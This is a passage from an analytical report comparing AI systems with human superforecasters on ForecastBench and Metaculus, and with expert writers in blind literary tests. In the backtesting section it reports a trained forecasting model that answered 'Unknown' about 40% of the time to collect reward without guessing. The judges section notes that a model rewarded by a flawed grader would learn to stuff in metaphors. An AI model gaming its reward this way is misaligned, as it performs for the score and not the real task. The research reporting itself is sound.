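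Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best AI systems were 0.017 points behind superforecasters on the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had scored 0.117, and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later, so the remaining gap was about the size of one year's improvement. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

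In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41 for a system from the start-up Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it, and at 0.14 a modest human lead is still quite plausible.

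Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, and was the first named system to do so. The Institute thinks this matters more than success on dataset questions, where language models have an advantage because the work is mostly looking up numbers. Market questions more often concern one-off events.

Professional forecasters also beat bots in Metaculus's next comparison, for spring 2026. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published on 2 September, reports that the bot team's score had risen to −1.25. Three days later, AI systems took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots that no AI had won before. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had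 raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and it gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest. That favours bots that can check the news every day over people whose jobs leave them less time to do so.

In the newest comparison, for summer 2026, the bot team scored −0.26 against ten Pros, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). But the best Pros were still ahead of the best individual bots. In Wilson's individual ranking, four of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

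### How far behind mathematics

The table measures forecasting's lag behind mathematics from two events, the July 2025 Olympiad result and Epoch AI's May 2026 verdict on the standard mathematics tests.

| Forecasting landmark | Date | Months after the Olympiad result | Months after Epoch AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions | May 2026 | 10 | 0 |
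| Probable parity on ForecastBench as a whole | July 2026 | 12 | 2 |
| First AI win in the Metaculus Cup | September 2026 | 14 | 4 |
| Clear win over a team of Pros | Not by December 2026 | At least 17 | At least 7 |

The best single estimate is probably about a year after the Olympiad. That may be slightly too late, because ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new system. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, lists the leading Cassi entry under the date 10 May 2026, which suggests the system was already good enough ten months after the Olympiad.

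The standards also differ, because the Olympiad compares AI systems with gifted school students, while the forecasting tests compare them with experienced adults chosen for their track records. If the standard in mathematics were research mathematicians, AI systems would reach it later, and forecasting would lag mathematics by less.

Parity could also mean that both sides are close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten considers this possibility, but thinks it's about 70% likely that AI systems will keep improving until they are far beyond the best people. If he is wrong, AI systems have matched people partly because there was little room left to improve.

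### Whether the human baseline was fair

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the July announcement within days. *Not So Fast* points out that the Institute compared forecasts from AI systems that keep improving with forecasts people made once, in July 2024. Those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how superforecasters normally work. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

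It also criticises the questions. The Institute's own examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can settle these from sports or climate records, so they are very different from the questions about unprecedented political crises that clients bring to Good Judgment. Good Judgment's earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that the questions resolved so far skew towards short horizons and dataset questions.

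The Forecasting Research Institute had conceded part of this in its announcement. It listed the 2024 baseline as a caveat, said the statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and described its results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It also promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026.

The Metaculus results make the old baseline less of a concern, because the Pros answered the same questions as the bots in the same season and the gap still almost disappeared. In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus to support its own position, since the Pros had won the earlier tournaments by a large margin. The spring 2026 analysis came out six weeks later, and Metaculus's results no longer supported that position.

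The complaint about teamwork is harder to assess. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which cancels out many individual errors. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025) thought this unfair to the AI systems, since it compared a single model with a crowd. But forecasters who answer separately miss the benefits of a good discussion, such as learning a fact that only one of them had noticed. A team of superforecasters working in their usual way might still beat the AI systems.

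### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 36 cents is roughly a 36% forecast. A system could therefore score well by repeating the price. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

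Dominus worked out what copying would earn. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which constant guesses of 50% earn 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. On market questions in August 2026:

- ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.
- A forecaster who copied the displayed price would have scored 70.9.
- The superforecasters scored 75.6.
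- Cassi's system scored 76.6.

So the typical baseline model would have done better to copy the price than to adjust it. Dominus then tested 527 entries separately against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. (With 527 tests, a few entries will look good by luck.)

This doesn't count against parity, because it applies to the people as well. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Tested alone, both they and Cassi's system beat the market, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Dominus thinks it is fair to test these two alone because other people had named them in advance. Both have a proven advantage over the market by this looser standard and neither does by the stricter one, so neither standard separates the best AI system from the superforecasters.

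The Institute told Dominus that the market price is the right reference for systems that can use search tools. It had already reported publicly that the top models had the crowd's forecast and that the best model without it was less accurate. Dominus accepts that the Institute disclosed all this, and objects mainly to how other people repeat the headline.

There is some evidence that AI systems can match a prediction market's accuracy without seeing its prices. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight recent models questions dated 1 July 2026 and blocked pages from known prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, six of the eight models came close to the market's accuracy, and the best three scored slightly above it. Without search tools, all eight were less accurate than the market. Fifty-four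 questions are too few to show that any model is better than the market. News articles sometimes quote market odds, but simple copying can't easily explain the result.

Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on decisions about American interest rates. The AI only matched the market, and according to its written reasoning for one meeting, it had relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. But when an event happens, having forecast 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score for that event by 0.0064, so it would take many such cases to show superior judgment.

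*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a self-published preprint, claims that superforecasters add far more information beyond the market price than models do. It appeared in June, before the July results, and its evidence on human forecasters comes from the same single round.

Copying the market earns nothing, so trading profits could show that an AI system forecasts well, but two reported gains don't settle the matter. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, the start-up that came fifth in the Cup, made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio in about three months. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that a co-founder of another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months. FutureSearch's gain is too small to be strong evidence. We know about the Preseen co-founder's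 gain because it is one of the best returns in the history of the market Kalshi, and a list of winners doesn't show how many people tried the same thing and lost.

### Turning the past into training data

Backtesting can train a forecasting model as well as test it, because the model still has to predict anything that happened after its training data ends.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, show how this works from start to finish:

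1. They collected about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025.
2. A language model turned each article into up to three forecasting questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date.
3. A second model threw out unclear questions and removed wording that gave away the answer. About 52,000 questions survived.
4. The model in training received a question, sometimes with passages from older news, and gave an answer with a probability.
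5. Another model compared the answer with what had happened, and the training algorithm reinforced forecasts that scored well.

The choice of reward matters. Suppose the model gives an answer with probability $q$. Its score is $1-(q-1)^2$ if the answer is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong, which encourages honest probabilities. But on a hard question where the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, the expected score is only

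$$0.1 \times 0.19 - 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

The model could get almost as much reward by refusing to guess, and it answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every correct answer, which raised the expected reward for that guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers then fell to about 4%.

The resulting model has only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but its forecasts were competitive with those of much larger models of the time. On questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than an OpenAI model with 120 billion. Its confidence also became more accurate on general knowledge and science tests. But training only on open-ended questions did not improve its answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

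### What leaked information does

This kind of training and testing works only if the model can't see the answer. Over 40% of the questions selected by Chandak and colleagues' pipeline originally contained the answer in their text. When they trained a model on questions without removing these leaks, it became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints instead of reasoning about events. Leaks in test questions make a poor forecaster score well.

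Web search is a common source of leaks. An article from last June may have gained a paragraph in August, and a search engine may rank an obscure page highly because of what happened later. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues built an archive of 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date and had a language model check live web pages for later information. The checker withheld 16% of the pages it reviewed. The archive can't contain later news, yet using it alone gave about four fifths of the improvement that the archive and web search gave together, so most of the benefit of search came from real research rather than leaks.

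The headline results from ForecastBench and Metaculus don't depend on backtesting, because their questions were still open when the forecasts were made. But start-ups can use backtesting to improve the systems they enter. They change the instructions or data, clear the bot's memory, and run the same past questions again, which human forecasters can't do because they remember the outcomes.

### Search tools and several models

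Many leading AI forecasting systems are ordinary language models with a scaffold, a program that organises their work. The two systems that tied for second place on ForecastBench in early 2026 used very different scaffolds. xAI let its model search the web and the social network X and run code, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's program broke each question into smaller ones, searched for and filtered recent information, collected forecasts from two OpenAI models and had a language model review their reasoning.

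Averaging forecasts helps because the Brier score squares errors. If one model gives a probability of 60% and another gives 90%, and the event happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The averaged forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the separate scores, and it scores better whenever the forecasts differ.

On market questions, Cassi's system had one more step, in which a language model could revise a forecast that was far from the market price. According to Bastani and colleagues, this improved the system's score by nearly 0.01, which is more than half the gap between it and the superforecasters at the time. Part of the system's rank therefore came from using the crowd's forecast, as sensible human forecasters also do.

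Scaffolds can't explain most of the progress since 2024, though, because general models improved too. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* said models without scaffolds were approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of Metaculus's users but were still far below the Pros. By November, Astral Codex Ten put general models only about six months behind the specialised systems.

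### Research or judgment

Robert de Neufville, who writes the newsletter Telling the Future and works with Preseen, thinks AI systems have caught up mainly by doing more research. In August 2026 he still thought their judgment was generally worse than people's, because they lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience. But he also thought such judgment matters less in forecasting than he had once believed.

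He argues that people often use judgment as a shortcut. A human forecaster estimating whether a government will survive a confidence vote could look up every comparable case, but that might take a week, so they rely on a general impression. An AI system can do the research in half an hour, so it can base nearly every step of a forecast on a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel.

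Wang and colleagues' results partly support him. Across their eight models, the number of pages a model read was closely related to how much search improved its forecasts (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Accuracy without search was only weakly related to that improvement (0.24). But Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without search, opened less than one page per question and still finished within a point of the best model, so how well a model forecasts without search matters as well.

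The mistakes also suggest that research can't replace judgment entirely. On about a quarter of the questions, the models on average did worse than someone who always says 50%, whether or not they could search. Wang and colleagues looked at examples and found three kinds of error:

- Models trusted a specific rumour, such as a launch date on social media, over a newer official statement.
- They followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, as when every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend.
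- They applied a true fact to the wrong case, such as the production schedule of a different coin.

The last error shows a difficulty with de Neufville's distinction. A base rate is useful only if the past cases are similar to the one being forecast, and deciding which ones are similar takes judgment. AI systems seem to need less judgment than people do, because they can look at many more cases, but they still need some.

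Mantic, the start-up that came second in the Cup, claims an advantage in judgment too. Its co-founder Toby Shevlane told Inc. Russia that AI systems are less inclined to go along with majority opinion. Early in the tournament, Mantic's system gave Abelardo de la Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, while the average participant gave him 30%. He won, but this is very weak evidence of better judgment, because it is a single example chosen by the company and candidates given a 40% chance should lose more often than they win.

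### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Most questions in these tests ask whether something will happen, but people making decisions usually want to know what will happen *if* they do something. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. The Institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that they expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The Institute was preparing a better test.

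Causal questions are harder still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance the economy will be bad and that the winning party makes no difference to it. Voters choose the Democrats 80% of the time when the economy is bad and 40% of the time when it is good. Then

$$P(\text{bad economy} \mid \text{Democrats win}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 67\%$$

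while the chance of a bad economy if the Republicans win is 25%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but someone who read them as advice on how to vote would be badly misled. A forecaster could include more conditions, such as the state of the economy before the election, and an AI system could work through a thousand combinations that no person would have time for. Whether this works is hard to test in a world that happens only once. The Institute is trying it in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

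Testing is most obviously a problem for long-range questions, because the Cup covers four months and a 50-year forecast takes 50 years to check. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an advantage over periods of years, but he says good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

AI progress is another weak area. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. One explanation is that base rates mislead when a field is changing fast, and reasoning from general principles does better. Another is that questions about AI progress are all connected, so a single mistake produces many wrong forecasts.

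### When more capable models do worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models forecast worse on questions about things that grow faster and faster and then may suddenly stop, such as epidemics and housing bubbles.

The researchers asked up to 30 models for a range instead of a single probability. For example, a model might give a 10% chance of fewer than 200 cases and a 10% chance of more than 5,000. They scored each range with a measure that in effect adds up the Brier score at every possible threshold, so a wild overestimate gets a worse score than a slight one. Then they compared the scores with each model's general capability.

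More capable models tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.62) at forecasting simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them. They tended to be more accurate (+0.61) when growth was steady before the same sort of sudden drop. Stronger models detected the exponential trend more clearly and extended it further, so their forecasts were much further off when it broke. The same pattern appeared in data on Covid-19, American house prices and hyperinflation.

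In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices in Brazil in the late 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

The usual tests would not reveal this. On yes-or-no questions about the same simulated worlds, stronger models did better. If the question is whether prices will at least double, a model that expects them to rise a millionfold scores no worse than one that confidently expects them to triple. ForecastBench's planned questions about ranges should help reveal it.

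Merrill and colleagues picked the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth trends had already broken, which makes the failure look more common than it is. But they also tested every usable US measles season from 1928 to 1962, and the correlation at 20 weeks ahead was still −0.41. Influenza, which grows less explosively, did not show this effect. In the tests on real data, the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and often hid what the numbers were about. Telling the models that the figures were Covid-19 cases removed the problem, but naming the country in the hyperinflation data made no difference. The most capable model they tested was Claude Opus 4.6, so later models may do better.

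### Which view the record favours

On short, ordinary questions, the record favours the view that judgment comes with general capability. General models got steadily closer to skilled people as they improved at everything else. Many closed most of the gap with only search tools and some averaging, and one person working part-time built the Cup's winner on top of them. If AI systems needed long practice on resolved questions to forecast well, the specialised companies should have a much larger lead. However, developers may have trained general models on resolved questions without saying so.

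The view that progress follows feedback better explains the remaining weaknesses. Doubts about AI forecasters are now mostly about conditional, causal and long-range questions, where feedback is scarce. The results on explosive growth are a particular problem for the first view, since greater capability made those forecasts worse. But nobody has measured most of these weaknesses in the newest systems, so some may reflect a lack of testing rather than a lack of skill.

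De Neufville's argument gives some support to the third view, that forecasting provides little evidence about philosophy. If AI systems caught up largely by looking up more cases than people can, part of their success depends on data that philosophy lacks, since there is no record of how often moral theories have turned out to be true. Skill at weighing conflicting evidence should carry over, but Wang and colleagues found that the models still made elementary mistakes there.

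## Literary quality: what expert readers find in AI writing

Researchers have to measure literary quality by asking readers, because stories, unlike forecasts, can't be checked against an outcome. The results depend a lot on which readers they ask. In the most detailed comparison of human prose with prose by AI models from 2024, trained writers strongly preferred the human prose, while general readers thought the AI prose was slightly better written. When the researchers trained one of the models further on a single author's books, even the trained writers leaned towards the AI prose.

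### Choosing between unsigned passages

The usual test is a blind paired comparison. A person and an AI model get the same assignment, and a reader sees both passages in random order, without names, and picks the better one. Making readers choose avoids relying on scores, which are hard to compare because one reader's seven out of ten may be another reader's five.

An AI model's win rate depends on which human writers it is compared with, so winning 60% of comparisons could mean that the model is very good or that the writers are weak. Comparisons of single passages also can't detect repetition across a model's work. A model that told everyone the same touching story would do as well as one that invented a new story each time, because no reader sees enough of its work to notice.

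To find out whether readers share a standard, researchers often use a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two readers agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Readers who choose at random between two passages agree half the time, so $P_e$ is 0.5. If two readers agree 80% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.6, and if they agree 54% of the time, it is 0.08.

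General readers' preferences can show what pleases the public, but they are a poor test of literary merit. A 2024 experiment found that people preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, object that 90% of the participants rarely read poetry and two thirds didn't know the poets. Such readers may prefer poems that are easy to follow.

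### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers, almost all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. The writers and the models received the same brief, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage.

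The study had two conditions:

- *Prompting.* The models worked from the brief alone. Three people wrote a passage for each of the 50 authors, and each passage faced one from a model, which made 150 pairs.
- *Fine-tuning,* which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, keeping the passages behind the test out of the training data. Each copy wrote one passage, which faced three human ones, making 90 pairs.

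The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the passages, but no writer judged their own work. For each pair, three writers and about 20 general readers chose the better-written passage. In a separate test, readers also saw the author's original passage and chose the one that imitated its style more closely.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can look more dramatic than they are. The ratio divides the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human one. If the AI wins with probability $p$, this comes to

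$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time.

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted | AI chosen | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained readers, fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
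| General readers, fidelity | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

When judging quality, trained readers chose the AI writing more than twice as often after fine-tuning. The interval around their rate after fine-tuning runs from about 52% to 63%, so the AI's lead among them could be slight, and the estimate rests on only 30 AI passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper with the same panel of experts, reports a larger swing. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and the AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning.

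Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned AI beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. But this count pools experts with general readers, who made up 21 of the 24 judges for each pair, so it shows little about what experts thought.

The trained readers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On quality, kappa for the trained readers was 0.41 with prompting and 0.67 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the groups gave different reasons for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, whereas trained readers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

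### Hidden ability or better imitation

The study provides some good evidence of elicitation, meaning that fine-tuning brought out an ability GPT-4o already had. The prompted models had 20 samples of each author's prose, yet an AI detector still flagged their writing 97% of the time. After fine-tuning, it flagged 3%. The median cost was $81 per author, and models trained on more books did no better than those trained on fewer. If fine-tuning had been teaching GPT-4o to write well from scratch, more books should have helped.

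But the brief supplied the characters and the events in order. Deciding what to write about and sustaining it over a whole story are a large part of literary judgment, and this study tested neither. Some of the model's taste also came from the writers it imitated, since a good imitation of Marilynne Robinson copies her choices of rhythm and image. The human writers were imitating too, but each fine-tuned copy of the model had trained on everything its author had published. Trained readers' opinion of the AI rose more on fidelity to the author's style than on quality, as one would expect if much of the improvement came from better imitation.

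Readers judged quality without the original in front of them, so imitation probably doesn't fully explain the result. Plausibly, GPT-4o could already write prose without the usual AI habits, and training on the author's books taught it which sentences to prefer. If so, the study would be fairly strong evidence of hidden skill at prose style but weak evidence of hidden literary judgment. A more informative experiment would fine-tune a model on good books, then ask experts to judge stories it wrote from its own ideas without imitating anyone's style.

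Two projects come closer to that experiment, though neither used independent expert readers. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compares a model optimised for fiction with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It reports that the fiction model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven of the project's own automatic tests of narrative craft and had the best score on four. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), researchers trained a model using written marking criteria that experts had helped to shape. In a blind comparison, they preferred its story continuations to the untrained version's by 19 to 1, but they were judging their own system.

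### The models of 2026

The prompting results are dated, because GPT-4o and its rivals are about two years old. There seems to be no published blind test in which expert readers compare 2026 models with human authors. The closest is Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, in which professional writers compare models with each other. Its August 2026 ratings let us compare older and newer models from the same company. The last column assumes that the ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, where a gap in points gives an expected share of wins.

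| Older model | Newer model | Expected share of wins for the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (955) | GPT-5.6 Sol (1061) | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (1015) | Claude Opus 5 (1055) | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1053) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (1075) | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (1054) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (1069) | 52% |

The newer model scores higher every time, as one would expect if writing improves along with general capability. But only OpenAI's gain is clearly larger than the margin of error. The ranking also follows general capability only loosely, since Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, ranks above both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 leads overall with a score of 1118.

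These ratings have other limitations. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, and its benchmark's tasks include business documents and everyday messages as well as fiction. The ratings are also relative. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* warns that, on a similar scale, a model's rating can change when other models join or leave the comparison, even if its stories stay the same. *Hemingway-bench* rates no human writing, so its results can't show whether its best model would beat the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study or lose to them badly.

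In a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, more than 86,000 general readers compared passages by famous authors with passages by Claude Opus 4.5, a more recent model, and 54% preferred the AI's. According to the forum post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, the model had seen each human passage and wrote its own version, and readers split evenly over a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. The overall result is close to the 57% preference for prompted models among general readers in the earlier study, but the human writers were much stronger this time. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read argues that the quiz was not a turning point because it was already well established that non-experts modestly prefer AI text.

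All this makes it hard to say how many months AI's literary writing lags behind its mathematics. In 2025, the same year as the Olympiad result, a study found that a fine-tuned GPT-4o matched trained writers on short imitations. Nobody has shown an ordinary model doing the same.

### Training on what most people like

One explanation for weak AI prose is that developers train models on the preferences of average raters. A choice between two passages doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one. Suppose one reader in five loves a strange passage and the other four slightly prefer a competent, forgettable one. The strange passage will lose 80% of the comparisons, however much the fifth reader loves it. A model trained on such choices will learn to avoid writing anything strange.

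Expert and general readers disagreed in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, which fits this explanation well. Prompted models, which had been through this sort of training, already pleased general readers but not experts. General readers agree so little with each other that their individual tastes mostly cancel out, leaving the few they share, such as a liking for clarity. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, describes ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat".

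Experiments on training give more mixed evidence. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed small models through stages of training and had them write stories and judge other models' stories. Later training made their writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing. At least in small models, this training seems to change what a model writes more than what it can recognise as good, which gives some further support to the idea of hidden ability.

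Raters can't be the only cause of the sameness in AI writing, though. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces some of it to base models, which haven't been trained on preferences. It also cites several studies that found preference training makes output less varied, but also one that found preference-trained models can do better than base models when quality counts as well as variety.

### How alike the outputs are

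The other common explanation is sameness. This can mean that one model keeps giving similar answers, or that different models answer alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed both. In its best-known test, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, and the 1,250 answers fell into two main clusters.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined the original study's finding and found less sameness. It collected 750 answers from 15 models on each of 12 topics, and the answers on every topic formed more than two clusters. It also argues that the original study compared the models with too weak a baseline. The baseline matters because people have favourite metaphors for time too, and a thousand people would probably repeat each other a good deal.

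*StoryScope* (2026) directly compares human and AI writing, using 61,608 stories. It classifies them by narrative features, such as how openly the theme is stated and whether events come in order, and ignores sentence style. These features separated human stories from AI ones with a score of 93.2%, where 100% is perfect. AI stories were more explicit about their themes, tidier in cause and effect, and more chronological, while human stories varied more. Fine-tuning on the style of a short passage wouldn't obviously correct any of this, because changing these features means rebuilding the story.

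The models don't all write alike, however. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could each identify the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models from different companies may well write similar kinds of story in recognisably different prose.

Sameness is visible only across many stories, so a reader who sees just one may never notice it. But experts count originality as part of quality, and greater general capability may not improve it. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) summarises earlier findings that common post-training methods improve problem solving but reduce the variety of a model's output as a whole. If that trade-off persists, the training that makes models better at mathematics could make their fiction more uniform.

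### Language models as literary judges

Developers could in principle train models on expert taste instead, but this would be expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained readers $75 for ten comparisons of quality. At that rate, one expert verdict for each solution checked in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would cost around $40 million. LLM judges are far cheaper, but useful for training only if their verdicts resemble those of good readers.

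Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 human stories and 100 AI stories. People rated the two groups about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. An LLM judge gave every AI story the maximum of 5 for creativity, originality and overall value. On the human stories, its creativity ratings were only weakly related to people's (a rank correlation of 0.23), and its surprise ratings were unrelated to theirs (0.01).

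A judge that gives every story a perfect score is useless for training. Having it choose between two stories avoids that problem but can introduce others. In *POLARIS* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored Claude Opus 4.6's stories higher than GPT-5.4-mini's (83.0 against 74.9) when it marked them separately, but picked Opus's only 9% of the time when it compared them in pairs. The order of the two stories strongly influenced its choices, though other judges in the same test were steadier.

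Direct comparisons with expert writers are rarer. Surge AI reports that the automatic grader behind EQ-Bench, a popular writing leaderboard, agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. In one case the grader preferred a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences, which one expert called excessive to the point of parody. Surge AI has an interest in making a rival leaderboard look bad, and this grader used Claude 3.7, an old model. Still, the example shows how training could go wrong, because a model rewarded by such a grader would learn to add metaphors.

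Training a judge for the task helps somewhat. In *LitBench*, the best ready-made judge agreed with human preferences between pairs of Reddit stories 73% of the time, and judges trained on about 44,000 such pairs reached 78%. But these are Reddit users' preferences, so a judge that matched them better would also reproduce the problem with average raters more closely.

Reported agreement may also be overstated, because test builders often leave out the hard cases. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of 263 pairs judged by professional evaluators after eight hours of practice with the marking criteria. A pair stayed in the set only if at least two of three evaluators agreed and the scores were clearly apart. Real training would include many pairs that are harder to judge.

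### If merit is only a matter of taste

Someone might reply that AI systems can't lag in literature, because there is no fact about which of two stories is better. On this view, trained writers who reject a model's prose are only reporting that they prefer other writing.

Trained readers who judged separately agreed far more often than chance would predict, which suggests that merit isn't purely individual taste. General readers agreed at close to the chance rate. The trained readers' agreement on quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 once fine-tuning removed the signs of AI. It should have fallen if they had agreed only because they recognized AI text and disliked it, so they were probably responding to something in the writing itself. Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues found a hint of the same thing without any AI involved. Literary scholars who rated very short stories without knowing who had written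 them tended to rate stories by more experienced authors higher, although the sample was small.

Agreement doesn't prove that there is a fact, since people with the same education may share the same prejudices. Nearly all of Chakrabarty and colleagues' judges were between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had come through similar programmes. Experts also disagree in ways that more training wouldn't remove. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* therefore separates the points on which professionals' judgments of creative work converge, which it attributes to shared good practice, from those on which their tastes legitimately differ.

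But a shared standard is enough for measuring AI progress. Even if the standard is only a convention, a model can meet it or fall short of it, and developers can train models to meet it if experts supply enough verdicts. However, expert agreement can't show that the experts' standard is better than the public's.

The standard experts use to judge writing may also change. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages to human ones. Many lost confidence in their own judgment, and some began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the prose. If they are right, a blind test leaves out part of what makes literature good, and an AI system wouldn't supply that part by writing better sentences.

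## Strategic advice: whether good predictions make good plans

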